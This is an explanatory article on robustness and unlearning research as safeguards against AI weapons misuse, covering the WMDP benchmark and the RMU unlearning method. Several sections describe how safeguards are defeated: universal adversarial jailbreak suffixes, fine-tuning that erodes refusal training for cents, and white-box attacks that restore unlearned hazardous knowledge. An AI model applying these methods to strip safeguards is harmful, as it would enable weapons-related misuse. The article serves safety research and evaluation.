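# Robustness and unlearning research as a safeguard against catastrophic AI misuse since 2023

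## Robustness, unlearning and weapons-related misuse: the background

Robustness research is the study of how machine learning models behave when their inputs are unusual or designed to make them fail. Unlearning research is the study of how to make a trained model lose something it has learned. Until about 2023, neither had much to do with weapons. Most robustness researchers worked on image classifiers, and most unlearning researchers worked on privacy. Then some of them turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and particularly to the danger that a model might help somebody build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Researchers call the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm "catastrophic misuse".

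Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who went on to direct the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had already argued that robustness was one way to help prevent AI catastrophes. The ML safety agenda that he and his co-authors set out in 2021 and 2022 grew out of earlier work on image classifiers.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an ordinary-looking input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A classifier identifies the animal correctly, but gives a different answer after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see.

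Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a wrong label chosen by the attacker, and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. These changes were far more damaging than random noise. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left a classifier right 51% of the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

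They also found that the altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Because of this effect, which researchers call transfer, an attacker can prepare an attack on a model he owns and then use it on one whose internals he has never seen.

Defenses were slow to arrive. As of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), no model had resisted such changes while keeping the best accuracy on clean images. The approach that lasted is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. For a training set of $n$ images it comes to this:

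$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{d\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(w,\,x_i+d,\,y_i)$$

Here $w$ is the model's parameters (its weights), $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image and $y_i$ is its correct label. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes $d$ that the attacker may make. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep the average loss low under those changes. In practice, the developer runs an attack on each training image, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals.

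Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so the method depends on an approximate search being good enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the results clustered tightly, which suggests, though it does not prove, that no similar search would do much better. Under attack, their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Against attackers without direct access to the network, accuracy rose to 95% on the digits and 64% on CIFAR10.

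A model with low loss on every change in $\mathcal{S}$ is safe only from those changes. The formula doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or makes some other change nobody thought to include.

### Unlearning as deletion

Unlearning began with a legal problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right, in many circumstances, to make a company erase their personal data. A company can easily delete a record from its database, but a model trained on that record may still carry traces of it, and retraining a large model for every request costs too much.

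Researchers therefore looked for ways to reach the same result with less computation. They call the data to be removed the "forget set" and the data on which the model's behavior must stay the same the "retain set." Ideally, the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain set. This standard suits requests to delete personal records, because the company knows which records to remove and removing them should barely change the model.

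It suits weapons knowledge much less well. No one can list every document that taught a model virology, and a model may be able to work out a fact it never saw from related ones. When researchers later spoke of unlearning hazardous knowledge, they kept the two sets but changed the goal to removing an ability, whichever documents had taught it.

### What the ML safety program claimed

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for machine-learning researchers who might work on long-term risks and rare but severe ones. They divided the work into four areas. Robustness meant building models that withstand adversaries and extreme events, and monitoring meant detecting malicious use and unexpected behavior. Alignment meant building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values, and systemic safety meant using machine learning to counter wider dangers, such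 as cyberattacks.

They had two arguments for studying adversaries. The first was about security. Organizations use neural networks to detect intruders and malware, and a detector that an adversary can fool is little use. The second was about AI systems with goals. Suppose that developers train one network to score how well an outcome matches human values, and another system to earn high scores. Training would reward the second system for finding outcomes that the scorer overrates, and those outcomes are adversarial examples. They also urged the field to study more than tiny changes to pixels, because a malware author has no reason to keep a malicious program almost identical to a harmless one.

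In the section on monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that malicious actors might one day repurpose AI systems "for assisting research on novel weapons". As a remedy they proposed anomaly detection, software that flags unusual activity for a human to examine. They also wrote that future models might give instructions for building bombs if a user prompted them carefully, and that once developers had identified a hazardous capability, they would have to prevent or remove it. One option was to "teach ML systems how to forget that capability". They added that it may be hard to tell whether a capability is truly absent, or only hidden or partly removed. This distinction is central to later tests of unlearning.

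Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected the four areas to existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. They took a formula from hazard analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign means only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. For a car crash, driving slower reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seat belt reduces vulnerability, which is also the role of robustness in their scheme. They measured reliability in "nines", where a system that works with probability $p$ has $k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each further nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. They did not expect perfect defenses, but thought removing vulnerabilities was worthwhile because it makes attacks harder and so discourages some attackers.

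Their case for adversarial robustness again rested mainly on systems that game a flawed measure of human values. They added, briefly, that people and machines will watch for destructive behavior and that these monitors must withstand adversaries. When they matched research areas to dangers, they assigned weaponization to systemic safety and anomaly detection, and conceded that "None of these areas decisively solve the problem". They did not list adversarial robustness for weaponization. They rated it highest for importance and lowest for neglectedness, since so many people already worked on it. In a worked example on the method of Mądry and colleagues, they noted that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive, and that most real-world image classifiers do not use it.

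The program listed weapons among the dangers and robustness among the remedies, but connected the two only loosely. If methods that descend from robustness and unlearning research now make it much harder to get weapons help from a model, the program arguably prepared the right tools, even if some were meant for another use. That claim is weaker if the methods fail against a determined attacker, or if the defenses that work owe little to the earlier research. Whether the program was relevant to catastrophe therefore depends on how each defense works and what happened when people tried to break it.

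### The turn of 2023

By 2023, public chatbots would refuse openly harmful requests. Developers had taught them to do so through refusal training, in which people or other AI systems judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred answers, including refusals, more likely. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote jailbreaks by hand, and developers patched them as they appeared.

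Automated attacks of the kind that worked on images had mostly failed on text, because language models read tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Zou, Wang and colleagues overcame this in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their group included Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, and staff of the Center for AI Safety. They used the weights of open models to search automatically for text that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. A single such text worked for many requests.

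They reported attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. On 100 requests not used in the search, a single text succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and 84% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with refusal training. They then tested texts prepared on open models against commercial systems whose weights they had never seen, using 388 requests. The right-hand column counts a request as a success if any of several texts worked.

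| Commercial model | Success with the request alone | Success with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The PaLM-2 figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because Zou and colleagues drew eight answers per request from that model and counted a success if any of them complied. Claude 2 resisted the attack far better than the others, but a failure rate of 2.1% is still only about 1.7 nines of reliability. Attacks transferred between chatbots as they had between image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues drew a pessimistic comparison with image models, whose best defenses they described as "almost never used in practice" because they are slow, lower ordinary performance and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack.

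These numbers show that refusals fail, but they are much weaker evidence about weapons-related misuse. The requests included profanity, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime, and an answer counted as harmful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, whether or not its instructions would have worked. Whether a model gives real help is a separate question of what researchers call uplift, meaning how much the system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the tools they would otherwise have.

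In October 2023 a second group showed that an attacker may be able to use fine-tuning instead of a clever prompt. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small new set of examples, so that its weights shift toward a particular task. Companies often do this to adapt a general model to their business. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on harmful examples, then tested them on 330 new harmful instructions across 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

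Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of under 20 US cents. Ten examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular collection of harmless instructions and answers, also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that refusal training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They inferred this from the models' behavior without examining their internals, but the inference is natural, since developers had used thousands or millions of examples to build the refusals and ten were enough to undo most of them in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

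Governments and AI companies were meanwhile starting to examine what dangerous knowledge models might have despite being trained to refuse harmful requests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had outside experts test whether the model could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In July seven American companies promised the White House to test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and in November the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. If a model did contain dangerous knowledge, refusal training was clearly weak protection against its misuse.

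### Two kinds of access

The protection a safeguard gives depends on what the attacker can reach. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users send it text and read its replies. An attacker with only this access can write jailbreaks by hand, or develop an automated attack on another model and hope that it transfers, but cannot see the model's weights or internal computation. The developer can screen requests and answers with separate software, keep records, close accounts and replace the model quickly. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that it might be practical to defend a system that outsiders can only query, at least against attackers who get few queries or none.

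Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers part of an insider's power. The customer uploads examples, the company does the training, and the weights stay private. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and to their knowledge OpenAI's checks on training data flagged nothing. The company still controls the training, though, and can use that control to add examples of safe behavior. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples into 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without them. That was still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

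An open-weight model, such as Llama 2, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After release, the developer cannot recall the file, make users mix safety examples into their training data, or keep a filter running on their machines. An attacker can run automated searches directly on the model, as Zou and colleagues did, and can also tamper with it by changing its weights or internal activations to remove the safeguards. The most common form of tampering is fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes while the model stays useful.

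Those internal activations matter to the defender too. As a language model processes text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called the text's representation at that layer. Szegedy and colleagues had studied representations in image networks, in a part of their 2013 paper unrelated to attacks. They looked for images that strongly activated one unit of a layer (one number in the list), and then for images that scored high along a random direction, which combines all the numbers. In both cases, the images had recognizable features in common. The paper concluded that meaning is contained in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

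Safeguards can also act on a model's internal representations. These methods try to change what the model computes when the subject is dangerous, whereas refusal training changes what it tends to say. Their designers hope that a jailbreak that disguises the wording will still lead to much the same internal state and so trigger the safeguard. An attacker who has the weights can try to change the representations back.

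The two agenda papers appeared in September 2021 and June 2022, and the two attack papers in July and October 2023. The first defenses built for weapons-related misuse came soon after the attacks, and Hendrycks is an author of all three. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators released an unlearning method together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Circuit breakers, which act on a model's representations to cut off harmful output, followed in June 2024. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), released in August 2024, trains a safeguard against simulated fine-tuning attacks, a setup very similar to the min-max problem of 2017.

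## Measuring hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark

Researchers need a way to measure a model's dangerous knowledge before they can judge a method for removing it. In early 2024 they had no public test for this. AI companies and governments ran private tests that covered only a few scenarios, such as whether a model could develop a biological weapon from start to finish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a test that anyone could run on any model. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000.

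A test of hazardous knowledge is hard to publish safely, because a list of what someone must know to build a weapon would help people build one. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about closely related knowledge, which is why they called the benchmark a proxy. Most of the later evidence on unlearning hazardous knowledge relies on WMDP scores, so its strength depends on how well the proxy measures dangerous knowledge.

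### How Li and colleagues built the test

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker must take and where a language model might help. In the biological model, the attacker plans an attack, designs an agent, makes it, tests it, and uses the results to improve the design until it is ready for release. They concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic because they expected advances in synthetic biology to make these easier to obtain or modify. To avoid spreading sensitive information, they included nothing on how to release such agents beyond what was covered in the questions on historical attacks.

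The cybersecurity threat model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The second stage accounts for 1,242 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, and the first for only 20. Li and colleagues weighted the test this way because the second stage is often the hardest part of an attack. Once an expert has packaged the code, much less skilled people can use it. The chemistry threat model covers obtaining materials, making and purifying a compound, and transporting and using it without attracting attention.

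The questions relate to the truly dangerous knowledge in three ways. Some cover precursors, which a person would have to learn first. For example, developing new viruses requires knowing how to make existing pathogens more transmissible, so a model that lost the precursor knowledge should also lose much of its ability to help develop new viruses. Other questions cover neighboring topics. In chemistry, the writers stayed near the boundary between harmless and very sensitive questions about making or buying a substance. A third group covers components. A cyberweapon needs several working parts, and a model that knows little about the parts will be less help with the whole. Many components also have legitimate uses, so the writers chose ones that are mainly useful for attack. They left out defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety, because removing it from a model could hinder the people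 who protect against these weapons.

At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked each question in those subjects for sensitive information. With help from outside lawyers, the team also checked the dataset against American export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain military and dual-use technical information.

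### Two versions of the benchmark

Writers give different sizes for WMDP because it has changed since its release. The Center for AI Safety's announcement described 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. Li and colleagues later found that a simpler method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), worked as well, and they replaced CUT with it. Their revised paper describes a benchmark of 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, published later in 2024, gives the same total and also uses the name RMU.

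The revised paper still includes two results from the first release: a comparison of unlearning methods across many settings, and a test of whether fine-tuning restores cybersecurity knowledge. These results use a different set of questions from the paper's main results, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### What a high or low score can show

Li and colleagues gave the model each question with its four answers and counted the letter (A, B, C or D) to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer. This gets around refusal training, because a model that would decline to discuss the subject in conversation still assigns a probability to each letter. The score therefore reflects the model's knowledge more than its refusal training. However, the model has to answer at once, without reasoning through hard questions.

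Random guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage scores of four ordinary models beside their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge over 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 68.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | 83.4 |

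The models rank in the same order on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as on MMLU, and in cybersecurity only the middle two change places. Four models are too few to prove much, but WMDP scores seem to largely follow general ability, so a high score alone is weak evidence of danger. Li and colleagues accepted this, because a model may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into the steps a weapon requires. WMDP is more informative when researchers compare a model before and after applying a safeguard. If the WMDP score falls sharply and the MMLU score barely moves, the safeguard has a specific effect.

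Li and colleagues put more weight on low scores, writing that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This inference is reasonable for an unaltered model but less safe for one trained to do badly on this material, since the training may have damaged the model's ability to answer without removing the knowledge. Li and colleagues checked for this by also examining the model's internal activations.

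A low score also does not show whether a model can use hazardous information it gets from elsewhere. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove dual-use biology and found that these models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues checked whether screening out sensitive information had left WMDP testing only harmless knowledge. They gave Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the public questions and the 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. They concluded that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy" for especially hazardous knowledge.

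This is useful evidence, but the paper overstates it elsewhere by saying the experiment shows that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The experiment shows only that one model's score on some biology questions moved together with its score on other biology questions. Nobody tried to carry out a task with the model's help, and the check left out cybersecurity and chemistry.

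Another difficulty is that the withheld questions came out of the same writing process as the public ones. For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used research papers that their question writers had drawn on. If the withheld questions draw on the same papers, unlearning would lower both scores even if the model kept a good deal of hazardous knowledge that those papers don't mention. O'Brien and colleagues took the keywords for their data filter from the same collection of documents, so their results carry some of this risk too. A stronger check would use sensitive questions written by a separate team from separate sources.

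### Questions that models can answer from the choices alone

A model can sometimes pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, because the wrong answers are badly written. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A simple decision tree scored almost 80% on it without reading the questions.

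O'Brien and colleagues looked for the same problem in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark. They gave three language models only the answer choices and found that the models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. They removed these and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. They also made a "cloze" subset, in which the model is not shown the options and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so they had to check which ones they could convert.

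These questions could raise a score substantially. A model that knew no relevant biology, but answered all 405 of them from the choices and guessed at the remaining 868, would get about 217 of the rest right by luck, for a total of 622, or 49%. No real model is likely to be both so ignorant and so good at exploiting bad options, but the example shows how far above the 25% expected from guessing a model without the knowledge might score. This matters for O'Brien and colleagues' own work because they trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. On the full set, they could not easily have told how much of that 50% reflected knowledge of biology.

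Not all 405 questions should be written off as flawed, though. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason. To separate the two, the toolkit has models answer from the choices alone and then guess the missing question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the original. The toolkit counts a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guess is wrong.

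*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also makes the more general point that success from the choices alone cannot show whether a test is flawed, because inferring the missing question takes ability. On WMDP, a model that reads four technical terms, recognizes the laboratory method that connects them and reconstructs the question has shown the kind of knowledge the benchmark is meant to detect. Some of the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues dropped may therefore have been good ones.

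Dropping the questions was probably still the right choice for their purpose. They wanted to know whether a model was ignorant, so removing points that an ignorant model could earn mattered more than keeping every good question. The smaller set is only slightly less precise. For a model that guesses at random, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from 25% through luck alone) rises from about 1.2 percentage points with 1,273 questions to about 1.5 with 868.

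### From multiple choice to laboratory work

The more serious doubt is whether answering such questions has much to do with making a weapon. Li and colleagues discussed a common form of this objection, that the real obstacle for a would-be attacker is obtaining materials and equipment. They replied that automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles in future, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. They added that some of their biology questions test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up at the bench, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment.

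These are decent reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't show that WMDP measures the right kind. Picking the correct answer from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, as a scientist must do when working out why an experiment failed.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to laboratory work than WMDP. Nathaniel Li and Dan Hendrycks, who were first and last author on the WMDP paper, also co-wrote the test. Its 322 questions combine text and images and cover practical problems in virology laboratories. For each question, the model must select every true statement from a set and no false ones. This makes guessing much less useful, because a random selection from five statements is right one time in 32.

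Götting and colleagues also gave the questions to expert virologists, who could use the internet and received questions matched to their specialties. The experts averaged 22.1%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. This score is much easier to interpret than GPT-4's 82.2% on WMDP biology, because Li and colleagues did not compare models with people. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its score already left little room for WMDP to distinguish between stronger models. WMDP is now mainly useful for research on safeguards, to test whether they lower a model's score.

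The result for o3 is more worrying than anything in the WMDP scores, but the test has limits. It did not allow test-takers to repeat a failed experiment, look at it again or ask a colleague, as a virologist normally can. The questions also come with the relevant details already selected. A beginner might not know which details to give a chatbot, or might be unable to carry out good advice. Only trials in which people do laboratory work with and without a model can measure how much difference its answers make.

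## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and recovering it

In March 2024, Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark along with a method for lowering a model's score on it. The final version of the method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), lowered scores on the biology questions almost to chance and left general ability nearly unchanged. By October 2024, two other groups had restored most of the lost accuracy, in one case by training the model on only five examples. Researchers have since disputed whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model or only makes it harder to reach.

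### How RMU works

Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge after showing the model only a sample of it, so they kept the WMDP questions out of the training data. Their forget set for biology was the collection of research papers the questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they gathered passages from GitHub and had a language model pick the most relevant ones. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

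RMU worked better with Wikipedia text as the retain set than with the general biology papers prepared for that purpose. When the retain set was too similar to the forget set, training on it risked reteaching the model the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

RMU fine-tunes one copy of the model and keeps the original frozen for comparison. The developer chooses a single layer to work on. Let $h(t)$ be the frozen model's representation of a token $t$ at that layer, and $h'(t)$ the representation in the copy under training. Before training starts, the developer draws a random direction $u$, which is a list of positive numbers rescaled to length 1, and chooses a scale $c$. Neither changes afterwards. For a passage of $n$ tokens from the forget set, the forget loss is

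$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h'(t)-c\,u\rVert^2$$

The expression between the bars is a squared distance: subtract one list of numbers from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. The loss is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same long, meaningless vector $c\,u$. For a passage from the retain set, the retain loss is the squared distance between the copy and the original:

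$$L_{\text{retain}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h'(t)-h(t)\rVert^2$$

Training lowers a weighted sum of the two, $L=L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the developer cares about leaving harmless text alone.

A toy example shows the trade-off between the forget loss and the retain loss. Suppose that the layer represents each token with only two numbers, that $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and that $c=10$, so the target is $(6,\,8)$. A hazardous passage has two tokens, which the original model represents as $(1,\,2)$ and $(2,\,0)$. Their squared distances from the target are $25+36=61$ and $16+64=80$, so the forget loss is 70.5. The retain loss is zero because the copy has not changed. After some training, the hazardous tokens have moved to $(5,\,8)$ and $(6,\,6)$, and the forget loss has dropped to $(1+4)/2=2.5$. Two tokens of harmless text have also moved, one by $(0.1,\,-0.2)$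 and the other by $(0.2,\,0.1)$, which gives a retain loss of 0.05. With $\alpha=100$, the total loss is $2.5+5=7.5$. A cruder update might move the hazardous tokens exactly to the target but shift both numbers of every harmless token by 0.5. Its retain loss would be 0.5 and its total loss 50, so training favors the first result.

In this example, the activations on hazardous tokens grew from a length of about 2 to about 9. Li and colleagues think this growth causes the damage, since later layers have trouble processing activations so much larger than usual. They also found that they could measure the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. This saves memory, which makes the method practical on larger models, but it leaves every other layer unchanged.

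Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), the method in the first release, resembled RMU in pushing activations along a chosen direction on hazardous text and holding them in place on harmless text, but it chose the direction differently. The developer prompted the model to act as a novice in a topic and then as an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get a direction meant to point from knowledge toward ignorance. RMU used a random direction and did about as well, which suggests that the method works by scrambling the activations and that the meaning of the direction matters little.

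### What the first tests found

The two versions gave similar results, although the scores before unlearning differ slightly because the question sets differ. Each cell gives the percentage score before and after unlearning.

| Version and model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUT, Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| CUT, Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
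| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. Of the three, SCRUB lowered biology accuracy the most, but only to 43.8%, and it almost destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, fell from 7.33 to 1.43 with SCRUB and to 7.10 with RMU. Li and colleagues noted that SCRUB does badly when the developer lacks most of the training data to be removed. Developers are normally in that position with hazardous knowledge.

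The overall MMLU score does not show how much accuracy a model loses in the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.9% on MMLU's virology questions, which is below chance, and from 63.0% to 50.0% on computer security. Yi-34B's accuracy on computer security fell from 84.0% to 46.0%. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%. Because virology and computer security are only two of the 57 subjects, a model can lose most of what it knows about viruses while its overall score falls by about a point.

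Li and colleagues saw the same spillover when they tested CUT on harmless subjects. Removing physics had little effect on mathematics, where accuracy fell from 34.6% to 33.5%. Removing law cut accuracy in jurisprudence, which the model was meant to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%, and accuracy on MMLU from 58.6% to 50.8%.

They then checked whether the knowledge was still there, first by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information.

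The second check was a jailbreak test using the automated search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps. On the unlearned model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor. The test provides very little evidence because it covered only two prompts, one for each subject, and Li and colleagues described it as qualitative.

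The WMDP paper also acknowledges that a model's WMDP score recovered when it was fine-tuned on cybersecurity text after CUT. According to the paper, because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". This is less of a problem for hosted models, which the method was built for, because their users have no access to the weights. If a customer pays to fine-tune such a model, the company can run the unlearning step again before putting it into service.

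### Five examples

The jailbreak test had another weakness, familiar from research on image classifiers. A defense can block an attack by disrupting the attacker's search while leaving the vulnerability in place, where a different search can find it. Researchers in that field therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They assumed an attacker with white-box access, who can read and change everything inside the model, and tested the version of Zephyr-7B that the Center for AI Safety had released with RMU already applied.

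They compared RMU with two other methods, using models they trained themselves. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a general unlearning method that makes the forget set's answers less likely, in a way closely related to running ordinary training in reverse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard form of refusal training, used here to teach the model to refuse questions about hazardous biology. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. Its score fell to 29.9% after RMU, 29.5% after NPO and 27.9% after DPO.

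WMDP's scoring method takes the most likely of the four answer letters, so refusals aren't supposed to affect the score. But refusal training with DPO on questions in the same multiple-choice format brought the score as close to chance as unlearning did. A low WMDP score therefore doesn't show by itself that a model has unlearned anything.

The table shows the score after each class of attack and, in brackets, the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restored. For example, RMU had lowered the model's score by 34.5 points, and fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set restored 32.5 of them, or 94%.

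| Class of attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Adversarial text before the question | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |

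RMU held up best against the passive method in the last row, which resembles the probing that Li and colleagues had done, and poorly against almost all the others. Both results make sense if RMU scrambles the activations whenever the subject is hazardous but leaves in place the weights that produced the knowledge. Reading the scrambled activations would then reveal nothing useful, but undoing the scrambling would bring the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues found that once a hazardous concept appears in the text, a model treated with RMU distorts its representation of every token that follows.

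NPO was the most robust of the three methods, and Łucki and colleagues saw in it "signs of deep unlearning". It also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of NPO's advantage may be general damage that no attack could easily repair. Damage does not fully explain the advantage, though, because DPO lowered MMLU accuracy further, to 49.7%, and its hazardous knowledge was still easier to recover than NPO's.

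Five passages can't have taught the model the answers to 1,273 questions, which is the main reason to think it still had the knowledge after unlearning. But the passages came from the forget set, which overlaps with the subject of the test, so Łucki and colleagues repeated the experiment with unrelated material. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised the test score to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO, and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With a thousand examples, all three returned to the score from before unlearning. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore reverse unlearning, just as Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that it can erode refusals.

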